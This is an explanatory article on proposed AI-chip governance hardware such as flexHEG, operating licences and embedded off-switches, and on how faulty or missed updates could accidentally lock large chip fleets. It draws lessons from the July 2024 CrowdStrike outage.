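# Faulty mass updates and the accidental disabling of governed AI chips

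## Chips that enforce updatable rules, and how an update can stop them

Companies train and run large AI models on accelerators, which are chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), built for the arithmetic these models need. A leading model needs a large number of accelerators, and only a few firms can make them, so people who want to govern AI have often focused on these chips. Some proposals would have a chip report its location or what it has computed. Others would have the chip enforce rules that an outside authority can change after the sale, and stop working when a rule forbids a job or a permission expires.

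A governed fleet is a large set of accelerators under updatable rules. Its chips load the same rules, so one faulty rule could accidentally slow or stop a very large number of them together. There is no known case of this, and the designs that would make it possible are still proposals.

### The parts of a governed chip

One of the more detailed designs is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, present it as a way for states that distrust each other to check and, if they wish, limit each other's AI development without seeing its technical details. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine the engineering.

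A guarantee processor, a small trusted processor next to the accelerator, checks the accelerator's work against the rules. For the stronger versions, Petrie and Aarne propose an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions can reach the accelerator. That position lets the guarantee processor block work as well as monitor it. A secure enclosure, a casing with sensors that detect physical tampering, surrounds all of these parts. If someone breaches it, the enclosure erases the secret keys inside, and in some versions it also destroys the accelerator.

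A chip's ruleset is the set of rules currently in force on it. New rulesets are delivered in the same way as new firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware, and both rely on digital signatures. A signer uses a private key to compute a signature from the file, and the device uses the matching public key to check it. The check fails if the file has been altered or was signed with a different key. Phones and laptops already check firmware this way, usually requiring only the manufacturer's signature. A flexHEG chip could instead require k-of-n approval, installing an update only if it has valid signatures from at least k different parties on a list of n authorised ones. Petrie and Aarne would let the required number vary with the stakes. A change to the whole system might need a supermajority, and a change to one parameter within a set range a smaller majority.

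An operating licence is a signed, time-limited permission that a chip needs to do some or all of its work. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a licence for general use amounts to a remote off-switch. They think it is the only reliable kind, because an owner who can block a stop signal still cannot forge a renewal.

Enforcement is optional in this design. An owner could use the guarantee processor only to produce signed evidence about past work, which Petrie and colleagues treat as a serious alternative to on-chip rules. A chip used this way does not block any work, so a bad rule cannot stop it.

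### One job, from request to refusal

Suppose a firm wants to train a model on 1,000 flexHEG chips, and the ruleset caps any workload at 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). Petrie and Aarne give an example with the same cap, in which the system halts a workload when it reaches the cap.

The guarantee processors first check that each chip has a current licence and recent enough firmware. The chips then power off and on to clear old data, and each interlock starts a new session with its operation counter at zero. The firm then declares which chips will exchange data. In one version of the scheme, each guarantee processor sends this list to an external governance system, which returns a certificate of approval and the other chips' public keys. In another version, the processor looks up the keys in a table on the device. Without the keys, the chips cannot set up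 the encrypted links they need to work as a cluster.

The firm's software then describes the computation to the guarantee processor, either all in advance or one operation at a time as the job runs. The guarantee processor checks the description against the ruleset. It can also recompute a random sample of the results to confirm that the accelerator is doing the declared work.

The counting is the clever part. A chip's own tally is not enough, because its data may embody work done on hundreds of other chips. Each interlock therefore keeps a log with one entry for every chip that could have influenced its data, and sends the log along with any data it passes on. The receiving interlock adds chips that are new to it and, for the rest, keeps the higher of the two counts. The total for the job is then

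total = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ,

where cᵢ is the highest count yet received for chip i. A single running total would go wrong. If one chip does 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends it back marked 3,000, the first chip would add that to its own 2,000 and arrive at 5,000. With separate entries it arrives at 3,000, which is right.

While the total stays under the cap, the interlock lets data flow, and the guarantee processor can sign a certificate for the finished model. When the total passes the cap, the interlock stops the flow and the job halts. The total is carefully measured, but the cap is whatever number the authority entered in the ruleset.

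### A limit in the wrong unit

In a hypothetical case, an authority reissues the cap of 10^26 operations. Its staff draft the rule in exaFLOP (units of 10^18 operations) and correctly write 100,000,000, but the ruleset field is in single operations. Every chip that loads the rule now has a cap of 100 million operations.

Petrie and Aarne put the peak rate of Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, at about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second. At that rate, one chip reaches the new cap in about 50 billionths of a second. The chip therefore classifies training runs, customer chatbots and any scientific simulations on the same hardware as forbidden.

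The security mechanisms would not stop any of this. The signatures are genuine, and the k signers may well have read the draft carefully, since "100 million exaFLOP" is the limit they agreed on. Petrie and Aarne's idea of a set range for parameter changes might help, because a value eighteen orders of magnitude below the old one would presumably fall outside the range and need the larger majority. But the additional signers would be reading the same draft and could miss the error too.

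The effect of a smaller error would depend on how many chips a job used. If the cap were mistakenly set a thousand times too low, at 10^23, a single chip at full speed would take more than a year and a half to reach it, and its owner might never notice. But a job on 10,000 chips would halt after about 83 minutes.

Petrie and Aarne list infrequent false positives among their design goals, meaning that the checks should seldom flag permitted work. This goal is sensible for a classifier that occasionally misjudges an unusual workload, but it fits the wrong-unit case badly, because there the error is in the rule and recurs on every chip that loads it.

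### Throttled, locked and bricked chips

The harm a faulty rule does depends on the state it leaves the chips in, and these states differ most in what is needed to recover the chips.

Petrie and Aarne discuss a fallback, or baseline ruleset, which is a permanent minimum version of the rules that partly throttles the accelerator and that no authority can revoke. The chip keeps working at reduced speed until it loads a corrected rule or a renewed licence. The baselines that Petrie and colleagues sketch restrict something other than speed. One lets a chip work only in a small cluster, and another lets it run only workloads that an authority has signed as safe. A firm that serves an approved model to customers might hardly notice these restrictions, but a firm halfway through a training run on 10,000 chips would have to stop altogether.

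A locked chip will not run workloads until someone with the right keys authorises it again. The hardware is sound and does not need replacing, but the owner cannot unlock it alone. The chip must receive a valid message, either a corrected ruleset with its k signatures or a fresh licence. Petrie and Aarne point out that the message can arrive by any channel, so even a chip with no internet connection can receive one. The chips in the wrong-unit example are locked in this sense, provided their guarantee processors still run and can still check a signature.

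A bricked chip is unusable unless it is repaired or replaced. FlexHEG designs include ways to brick a chip deliberately in response to tampering. Capacitors could send a destructive voltage through the chip, or the tamper circuit could set thousands of antifuses, tiny links that connect once and never disconnect. Petrie and Aarne also consider a layer of nanothermite, which burns hot enough to ruin the components beneath it. After any of these, the owner would need a new accelerator. Early versions might only wipe the memory that the system starts from, which would make a repair more likely to be possible.

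Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. If engineers build it that way, a bad ruleset cannot set off the capacitors. A bad firmware update could still brick a chip by preventing the guarantee processor from starting. Nothing on the chip could then check the signature on the repair, so someone would have to reach the hardware by other means.

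### Honest mistakes and hostile acts

An authority could also stop chips deliberately, by refusing to renew licences or by signing a rule that targets someone's work. Petrie and colleagues write that a global regime for controlling computation would have significant potential for abuse, and their main remedy is to require several major states to approve every rule. An attacker who steals enough signing keys, or finds a flaw in the code that checks signatures, could also send the fleet a rule that no legitimate party approved.

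In the accidental case, authorised signers approve a faulty rule or update that they believe is correct. The chips may end up in the same state as after an attack, but the protections against attack help only in part. Guarding the keys keeps outsiders from using them, and k-of-n approval restrains a single overbearing government, but neither does much about an error that all the signers have overlooked. Recovery should be easier after an accident, because the authority wants the chips running again and still controls its keys.

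### What exists in December 2026

The closest thing to a governed fleet in use today is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service from the American chip designer Nvidia. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Customers use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency. Nvidia will make it mandatory for "neoclouds" (cloud firms that rent out GPUs) outside the United States, but gave no start date (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026). Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes the service as free and open-source, and says it also monitors the health of GPUs and uses cryptography to check their integrity.

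The requirement is new. The title of an earlier NVIDIA blog post described the company's fleet-management software as "opt-in". *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the change departs from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls.

Fleet Intelligence reports on chips but does not stop them. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) noted at the launch that the service had no kill switch. The flexHEG papers show why this difference matters. A chip can establish its rough location by exchanging signals with a trusted landmark, a computer at a known place, because the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Petrie and colleagues describe two uses for this measurement. In location verification, the chip produces a statement that it is in an allowed area. In location restriction,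 the chip enters a restricted mode when it cannot confirm that it is in an allowed area. If the landmarks fail, location verification loses some records, while location restriction restricts every chip that needed an answer from them.

Congress is also mainly concerned with reporting for now. The Chip Security Act is a bill to combat the smuggling of AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad, which must be able to verify whether someone has diverted them illegally. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic audits at the customer's site would count, so on Rehman's reading an exporter might comply without adding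 any function to the chip, though Rehman disclaims any legal expertise. The quoted passage requires verification and doesn't mention disabling chips.

The bill is not yet law. Negotiators are considering it for the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, whose final text Rehman expected in December. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). In the latest development, on 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for the first time for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico.

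Nvidia opposed a proposal from US legislators to track AI processors and switch them off if an adversary used them illegally, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. In August 2025, Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because these would give hackers a way in and introduce other vulnerabilities (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). It seems to object less to tracking on technical grounds. Newsroom America relayed a report in *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that the tracking requirements were feasible.

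Nvidia's argument is about secret access and attackers. The flexHEG proposal partly answers it by calling for an open design that outsiders can audit. But even an open and well-guarded off-switch would act on a mistaken rule, and neither Nvidia nor the flexHEG proposal addresses that problem.

Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 that chips with FlexHEG parts built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier of AI, counted from when a manufacturer starts work. The power to lock a chip could arrive sooner. They think modified firmware alone might make existing accelerators depend on occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. The chip designers would have to cooperate, because their keys sign the firmware.

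## Design documents: how published schemes would make many chips stop at once

No one has yet run a fleet of chips that lock when a permission lapses, so the most direct evidence about how such a fleet could fail is in the published designs. They show what a chip would do in a given situation if built as described, but they give no failure rates and leave many details open. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes enforcement built into hardware as still largely theoretical. The designs are also less independent than their number suggests, because James Petrie is an author of all three flexHEG reports of 2025 and of most of the other designs below.

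The third flexHEG report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), has the fullest account of how updates would work. It covers chips whose rules several states set together.

### From a signed update to a locked chip

Aarne and Petrie start with a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, whose public keys go into the guarantee processor during assembly. In their basic configuration, every approver must sign every update, which is k-of-n approval with k equal to n.

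Petrie and Aarne give short pseudocode for the check on the chip. The guarantee processor computes a hash of the update, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. It then goes through the signatures one at a time, skips any from a signer it doesn't know or has already counted, and tests the rest against the stored public keys. Once k signatures have passed, it accepts the update. The procedure doesn't examine what the update does. An update can also change the list of signers or the value of k, so a faulty one could in principle leave a chip requiring signatures that nobody can produce.

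The approvers write a lifetime into each update. Aarne and Petrie's example is three months. A clock on the device tracks the time, and if the lifetime ends before the owner installs a newer update, the chip locks down or falls back to a baseline ruleset. The first lifetimes might be only a month, so that fixes for early bugs reach every chip quickly, and later ones could be longer. This makes sense for security, but renewals would be due most often while the signing organisation had the least practice at them.

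Petrie and Aarne describe another way to force updates, using operating licences that carry a minimum version number. The guarantee processor blocks the accelerator if it has run for too long without a new licence, or if its firmware is older than the minimum, so a chip with a new, genuine licence can still lock. If an authority typed 52 instead of 25 as the minimum version, every chip that loaded the licence would stop, and owners could not install the required version because it would not exist.

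An owner with a three-month licence can ignore a new rule for three months, which gives the authority a reason to prefer shorter licences. But shorter licences mean more work for operators and more deadlines to miss. For data centres with no internet connection, Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, links that carry data in one direction only, so that licences can come in without data leaking out.

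### Why the designs fail closed

A system fails closed if it stops when it cannot complete a check, and fails open if it carries on. The flexHEG enforcement designs fail closed because an owner can block a stop signal but cannot forge a renewal. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives the extreme case of a chip that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal because it is in an unknown place, physically shielded and offline.

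This argument seems right, but it also means that a long enough interruption at the signer will stop law-abiding owners' chips along with everyone else's. The chip can detect only whether a valid permission arrived before the deadline. It cannot distinguish a deliberate decision to stop it from an outage of the signing servers, a date missed by staff or an unresolved argument among the authority's members.

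Whether to accept this depends on how much the authority fears that an owner would cut the connection. Aarne and Petrie discuss a weaker arrangement in which owners prove which version their chips are running, and other states retaliate against those that fall behind. A missed update would then lead to a diplomatic complaint, but the chips would keep working. They object that a state could install an update, prove it had done so, and then secretly go back to the old rules. If the hardware prevents that, a state could instead delay until its rivals had updated and then be the only one still able to break the new rules. In an earlier version of the proposal, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues included a milder form of pressure, in which up-to-date chips would not work with outdated ones, but they were unsure this would be enough of an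 incentive.

### Five routes to a stopped fleet

A wrong rule, such as a cap written in the wrong unit, stops chips even though every component works as intended. In the other cases, the software, the renewal process or the clock fails, or the signers cannot agree.

Crashing code is the most familiar of these. A bug in new firmware could prevent the guarantee processor from starting or make it hang under certain workloads. With the interlock closed, a healthy accelerator would sit idle. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues wrote that further work might find ways to recover from a bad firmware update without compromising security. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne omitted that remark from the corresponding section and offered no recovery method there.

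A missed renewal affects only one owner's chips if that owner forgot to load a licence, but it can affect the whole fleet if the authority issued licences late or its delivery service broke down.

A clock that runs fast will make one chip's permission expire early, but an error in how the shared firmware handles dates could do this to every chip on the same day. Petrie and Aarne mention counting processor cycles instead of using a clock. A counter doesn't depend on the date, but it would let an owner save up permitted time by leaving chips unused.

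A deadlock over updates would disable chips without any malfunction. Aarne and Petrie write that all flexHEG devices would lock down if negotiators could not agree on the next update. They worry most about approvers who use the deadline to extract concessions, especially one that has secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips. An honest disagreement that ran past the deadline would also lock down all the devices.

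The risk of an accidental stoppage depends heavily on how many signatures are required. Suppose there are five signers, and each is unreachable on 1% of days, independently of the others. If all five must sign, the group cannot issue anything on about 4.9% of days. If any three are enough, it is stuck on about one day in 100,000. Real outages would be less independent, since the signers might share software or be caught up in the same crisis, and the calculation leaves out political quarrels. Requiring fewer signatures is still safer against accidents, but Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, because without one the others could agree on rules that throttle the chips or models a state relies on.

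### Extending the deadline

Aarne and Petrie's main remedy for deadlock is to let fewer approvers extend the lifetime of the current update. An extension might require a majority or only one signature.

An approver could use an extension to cheat. Suppose all the approvers sign a stricter update after learning of some new risk. One of them then secretly signs an extension of the old version and keeps using it in a few data centres, where the chips cannot detect that a newer update exists. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder, but again gives approvers the power to block one. With three blocs and a majority rule, any two could refuse to extend and make demands of the third.

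Aarne and Petrie suggest two technical safeguards. Chips could prove remotely which version they run, although an owner might claim that some had been lost in transit. Alternatively, each approver's signing key could sit inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details of this to further research, including whether the signing devices would run the same firmware as the fleet. If they did, an update that crashed the fleet could also disable the devices needed to sign the repair.

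An extension also does nothing about a faulty rule, because the version whose life it prolongs is the faulty one.

### The baseline ruleset as a safety net

Aarne and Petrie think that a baseline ruleset permitting most uses other than AI research and development could make a separate extension mechanism unnecessary, because an expired update would do less harm. Petrie and colleagues suggest that if authorities signed enough popular models and common workloads as safe, most chips that serve finished models could run on the baseline all the time. These chips would not need an operating licence, so a failure in the licensing service would not affect them. But authorities could not revoke the approvals, and a model's dangers may become known only long after its release.

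More generally, because no authority can force a change to the baseline, nobody can reliably fix its bugs without the owners' cooperation. This is serious when the bug is a loophole, because owners who benefit from it have no reason to install the patch. It is less serious when the baseline wrongly blocks legitimate work, since owners would want that patch. The greater danger in that case may be late discovery. If chips seldom use the baseline, there are few chances to find its faults, and the first large test might come when the whole fleet falls back to it.

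The return to the baseline can also come late. In the 2025 designs, a chip reverts to the baseline when its ruleset or licence expires, so a wrong rule with a three-month lifetime could bind chips for up to three months unless the approvers replaced it. In the 2024 version, Petrie and colleagues considered letting owners return their chips to the baseline at any time. That would free owners from a mistaken rule at once, but it would also let them escape a correct rule they disliked, if they could accept the baseline's own limits.

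| Failure | Extending the current update | Falling back to a baseline on expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | Prolongs the fault | Helps only after the rule expires |
| Crashing code | No help | Helps only if separate, working code can load the baseline |
| Missed renewal | Helps if the extension can reach the chip | Allows restricted work |
| Clock fault | Helps unless the clock has jumped past the new deadline | Allows restricted work |
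| Signers cannot agree | Helps if enough of them sign the extension | Allows restricted work |

Early chips would probably have no baseline ruleset to fall back on. Aarne and Petrie call such a ruleset technically very challenging for the first versions of the technology, which might also need an update every month.

Slowing the chip down is a simpler way to make a failure less harmful. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose circuits that restrict a chip's access to its own fast memory. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre GPU, the circuits reduced the speed of some language-model computations by up to 80%. They propose throttling partly because a full shutdown also disables harmless work and creates a single point of failure. Either a detector on the chip or an outside authority must trigger the throttle, and they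 acknowledge that an adversary might block an outside signal. A lapsed licence could be the trigger instead, in which case an owner's missed renewal would slow their chips rather than lock them.

### Offline licensing and the embedded off-switch

The idea of a chip that needs renewed permission is older than flexHEG. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, outlined a security module that would block a chip unless its firmware and any operating licence were valid and up to date (CNAS 2024). The research organisation RAND proposed a similar scheme called "offline licensing". According to the Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024), which opposed the scheme, each licence would cover a limited amount of processing, and the chipmaker or a third party such as the US government would supply the next one.

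*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a more detailed design. Petrie thought a firmware update could bring offline licensing to existing chips within a year. Each licence allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. The sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, enough for about 5.8 days at an assumed two billion cycles a second. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and checks its memory for another licence.

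Storing several licences in advance would protect an owner well against an outage at the regulator, but it would also let the owner keep operating for longer after the regulator decided to stop issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators could limit stockpiling by demanding proof, before issuing more licences, that old ones had been used. Stricter enforcement would leave every honest owner with a smaller reserve.

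Some of the design's security checks could themselves cause failures. To prevent reuse, a chip accepts only licences numbered higher than any it has used before. If a regulator mistakenly issued a licence with an enormous number, a chip that used it would then reject all licences with ordinary numbers. Petrie also suggests comparing several usage meters to detect tampering. If they disagreed, the chip would incur a penalty, such as losing the rest of its current licence. An accidental meter fault would incur the same penalty.

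Later proposals put more weight on policy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) presents offline licensing as something governments and developers might adopt in future if the risks warranted it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it as a "pause button" for AI development. Licenses could renew automatically in normal conditions, and the authority could deny renewals when risks were high. Automation would give people fewer chances to delay a renewal, but a service that entered its high-risk setting by mistake could deny renewals to the whole fleet before anyone checked.

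Petrie's 2025 design for an embedded off-switch builds the licence check into the accelerator's circuitry. Each chip would contain thousands of security blocks, small circuits that each control a simple but essential operation, such as routing data. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would occupy only about 0.5% of an H100.

When the chip powers on, every block's allowance is zero. Each block generates a nonce, a random number used only once, and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner. The authorising body signs a licence for that nonce. Once the block has verified the licence, it adds to its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the operation it controls.

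The design uses many blocks so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. This redundancy also makes accidental failures more likely, because a fault in a few blocks can spoil the whole computation. If each of 10,000 blocks had an independent one-in-a-million chance (an invented figure) of wrongly refusing, about 1% of chips would be affected. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could stop legitimate use, and expects the usual methods for checking chip designs to keep the risk down.

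After a power cut, the chips restart with no permission to run. The blocks also generate new nonces after a restart, so the owner cannot store a licence in advance. A data centre that loses power must therefore reach the authorising body before it can work again, even if its chips had days of permission left. For a broken connection, Petrie proposes licences that last for days and emergency delivery by satellite or on storage devices carried to the site. The longer licences help only chips that stay switched on.

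The signing service would also be a big operation. To estimate how often nonces might repeat, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day, which is two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. The public keys are wired into the chips, so the authorising body could not switch to new ones. If it lost every copy of its private keys, the chips would be permanently disabled. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, and using separate keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft. Separate keys would also limit the damage from a loss.

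### A week without signatures

A worked example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the renewal schedule. Suppose one million chips hold 90-day licences, and the signer is down for seven days. The expiry dates are evenly spread, and each chip renews only on its last day. About 11,100 licences then expire each day, and by the end of the week

1,000,000 × 7/90 ≈ 78,000

chips have locked. On average each has been idle for three and a half days.

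If all the licences expire on the same date, an outage that includes that date locks all one million chips, and any other outage locks none. For an outage at a random time, the chance that all the chips lock is 7/90, or about one in 13. The average number of locked chips is still 78,000, but a shared date replaces a moderate loss in each outage with a small chance of losing every chip. A firmware update that expires on a fixed calendar date would create the same risk for every chip that runs it. Aarne and Petrie do not specify whether their three months would run from an update's release or from its installation on each chip.

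Early renewal helps much more than spreading the dates. Let each chip start asking for its next licence r days before the old one ends, with the new licence beginning when the old one expires. At the start of an outage, chips with fewer than r days left have already renewed. In an outage of D days, where D is no more than 90, only those with between r and D days left will lock, so the share is (D − r)/90, or zero if r is at least D. For evenly spread dates this gives:

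| Renewal begins | Chips locked after a 7-day outage | Chips locked after a 30-day outage |
|---|---|---|
| On the last day | 78,000 | 333,000 |
| 3 days early | 44,000 | 300,000 |
| 7 days early | 0 | 256,000 |
| 14 days early | 0 | 178,000 |
| 30 days early | 0 | 0 |

With a shared date, renewing seven days early also removes the risk from a seven-day outage, provided the signer can handle a million requests at once. Petrie and colleagues suggest that states that had bound their own chips to a rule for a fixed period should also renew early, so that the others would have some warning if one state meant to let the rule lapse.

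A chip that renews seven days early can hold permission for up to 97 days, so a deliberate halt could take a week longer to reach it. Shorter licences would speed up a halt, but an outage would lock more chips. With 30-day licences and last-day renewal, the seven-day outage would lock about 233,000 chips. With licences of a week or less, it would lock all of them.

These counts understate the disruption if expiry dates vary within a cluster. If the 90-day licences in a 10,000-chip cluster expired on evenly spread dates, about 111 chips would lock on the first day of the outage, enough to halt any job that needs every chip. Giving all the chips in a cluster the same date and spreading the dates between clusters would be better, because a week's outage would then stop only about 8% of the clusters.

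## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The best-documented case of a faulty update stopping a very large number of machines involved ordinary Windows computers. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a bad file to customers of Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that this affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The outage disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and 911 emergency lines, according to Insurance Journal's *CrowdStrike Defeats Shareholder Lawsuit Over Huge Software Outage* (2026). CrowdStrike's own staff had released the file through the usual channel, believing it was correct.

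### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

Each protected machine runs a Falcon program called the sensor. CrowdStrike updates the sensor's code through new releases. Between releases, it sends out "Rapid Response Content", files of patterns for the existing code to look for.

In February 2024, sensor version 7.11 introduced a template for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, channels that programs on the same computer use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's engineers put a pattern in each of the template's fields, and the sensor compares it with a value collected from the machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a mismatch between the 21 fields the template defined and the 20 values the sensor's code supplied.

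The miscount did no harm for almost five months because the 21st field always contained a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, so the sensor did not need to look up a value for it. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two new sets of patterns, one of which had a non-wildcard pattern in the 21st field.

The next time Windows notified the sensor of activity on a named pipe, the sensor tried to fetch the 21st entry from a list of 20. Each entry is a pointer, the memory address of a value. The sensor fetched an unrelated number stored just past the end of the list. It checked that the number was not zero, treated it as an address and tried to read from it, but the address did not lead to valid memory.

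In an ordinary program, this mistake would usually crash only that program. But this part of Falcon ran in the kernel, the most trusted layer of the operating system, where code cannot fail and restart without affecting the rest of the system, so Windows halted the whole machine. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) found the same invalid read in crash reports from customers. This confirmation is useful because most of the other technical evidence comes from CrowdStrike.

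### Why the tests and the validator missed it

CrowdStrike had tested the template, but the tests did not expose the missing input. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. A stress test on 5 March put a heavy load on the sensor, using patterns that would match any possible value. CrowdStrike then released four sets of patterns in March and April, which worked as expected.

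A program called the Content Validator checked each new file before release. It compared the file with the template's definition, which listed 21 inputs, and not with the code that supplied the inputs. The tool engineers used to write patterns relied on the same definition. The validator could therefore confirm only that the file matched the definition, which was wrong.

Running the new file on a working sensor would probably have revealed the problem, but CrowdStrike did not require this for each new set of patterns. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company relied on the March tests, the validator and the earlier successful releases. Those releases were weaker evidence than they seemed, because none had used the field that failed.

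Microsoft's certification did not cover the file either. Its hardware laboratory certifies each new version of the sensor, using the content files current at the time. Content files that CrowdStrike writes later reach the certified sensor without going through those tests.

### Why content files skipped the staging

CrowdStrike released new sensor code in stages. It ran each version on its own machines first, then gave it to early adopters, and then offered it to everyone. Customers could also keep some or all of their machines one or two versions behind. None of these precautions applied to Rapid Response Content, so a customer who stayed two versions behind still received the bad file if that older version was 7.11 or later.

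CrowdStrike sent these updates out quickly because attackers change their methods quickly, and a pattern that arrives a week late may be of little use. But the July file was meant to gather data on *possible* new techniques, so a few hours' delay would probably have done little harm. CrowdStrike had built a fast route for urgent updates and was using it for routine ones too.

The company also regarded content as different from software, and it stressed in both of its reports that Rapid Response Content is configuration data and "not code or a kernel driver". This is accurate, but data determines which parts of a program run and what they read, so a new file can trigger a fault that has been in tested code for months.

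CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. By Microsoft's estimate, the file reached an average of about 109,000 affected machines a minute.

### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the machines

Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but a machine that had already crashed kept its copy on disk and read it again after restarting.

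Falcon's kernel driver loads early, so that it is already running if malicious software tries to start. Loading early also made the failure much harder to undo. *Microsoft changes Windows in attempt to prevent next CrowdStrike-style catastrophe* explains that many machines crashed before they could download the corrected file.

Someone then had to repair the computers by hand. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* describes starting Windows in safe mode, which loads only essential components, and deleting the faulty file. This is easy on one computer but very slow across thousands of offices, airport desks and hospital wards. Computers encrypted with BitLocker, which is built into Windows, might also need a recovery key before the repair. An organisation that kept those keys on a server running Falcon might have had to repair the server first. TechTarget noted a possible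 workaround for BitLocker.

The day after the outage, Microsoft released a tool that could start an affected machine from a USB drive, SecurityWeek reported. Microsoft also had more than 5,000 support engineers working on the recovery around the clock (Microsoft, 2024).

Customers got many machines working again within hours, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024). By the evening of 29 July, nearly eleven days after the release, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of its level before the update. CrowdStrike's reports give no figures for the days in between, so it is unclear how the pace of recovery changed.

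The 99% is a share of all Windows sensors, including those on machines that never crashed. If half of all the machines had crashed (an invented figure), a 1% shortfall would mean that 2% of the crashed machines were still down. However, the number of sensors online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the remaining gap may not have been due to the outage.

### What the outage cost

Delta Air Lines was the hardest-hit US airline and gave one of the clearest loss estimates. It counted $550 million in lost revenue and extra costs, less $50 million saved on fuel, according to Australian Aviation's *Delta Air Lines to face class action over CrowdStrike outage* (2025). The net loss of $500 million comes to about $71,000 for each of roughly 7,000 cancelled flights. Delta is suing CrowdStrike for its losses, so it has an interest in a high figure.

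CrowdStrike and Microsoft also dispute how much of this loss the faulty file caused. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that they blame Delta's slow recovery on its outdated computer systems and its refusal of help. They have an obvious interest too, but any estimate is difficult because losses depend on how well each victim had prepared as well as on how many machines failed.

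Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, writes that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies, the largest American companies by revenue, more than $5 billion. This figure leaves out smaller firms, public services and most of the rest of the world. It is best read as an order of magnitude.

CrowdStrike's shares fell 32% in the 11 days after the outage, reducing its market value by $25 billion. This was a loss to shareholders and reflected investors' expectations for the company's future. It does not measure customers' losses and should not be added to them.

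CrowdStrike's direct expenses were far smaller. Its *Commitments and Contingencies* records $60.1 million in the financial year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the next, after allowing for insurance. A later filing adds $18.1 million for the three months to April 2026. The total of about $196 million is less than half what Delta alone says it lost. The risk of losing sales and reputation gives a company further reason to be careful, but an authority that signs rules for AI chips has no customers to lose. Unless a law or treaty made the authority liable, it might bear even less of the cost of its mistakes.

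### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike announced a fix for each weakness in its root cause report of 6 August 2024.

| Weakness | Fix | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| The template defined 21 fields and the code supplied 20 values | Compare the two numbers whenever the sensor is built, and supply the missing value | Check in use from 27 July; corrected sensors due by 9 August |
| The sensor could read past the end of the list | Check the length of the list first | Written on 25 July; due for general release by 9 August |
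| The validator trusted the template's definition | Compare each file with the inputs that the code supplies | Due by 19 August |
| Tests used only wildcards in the 21st field | Test a real pattern in every field of every template | Done by 6 August for existing templates |
| Content went to all customers at once | Start with a canary group, then move to larger groups, and let customers choose when to receive content | Done by 6 August |

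Most of these fixes address this fault or similar ones, but releasing updates in stages can limit the damage even from a fault nobody anticipated.

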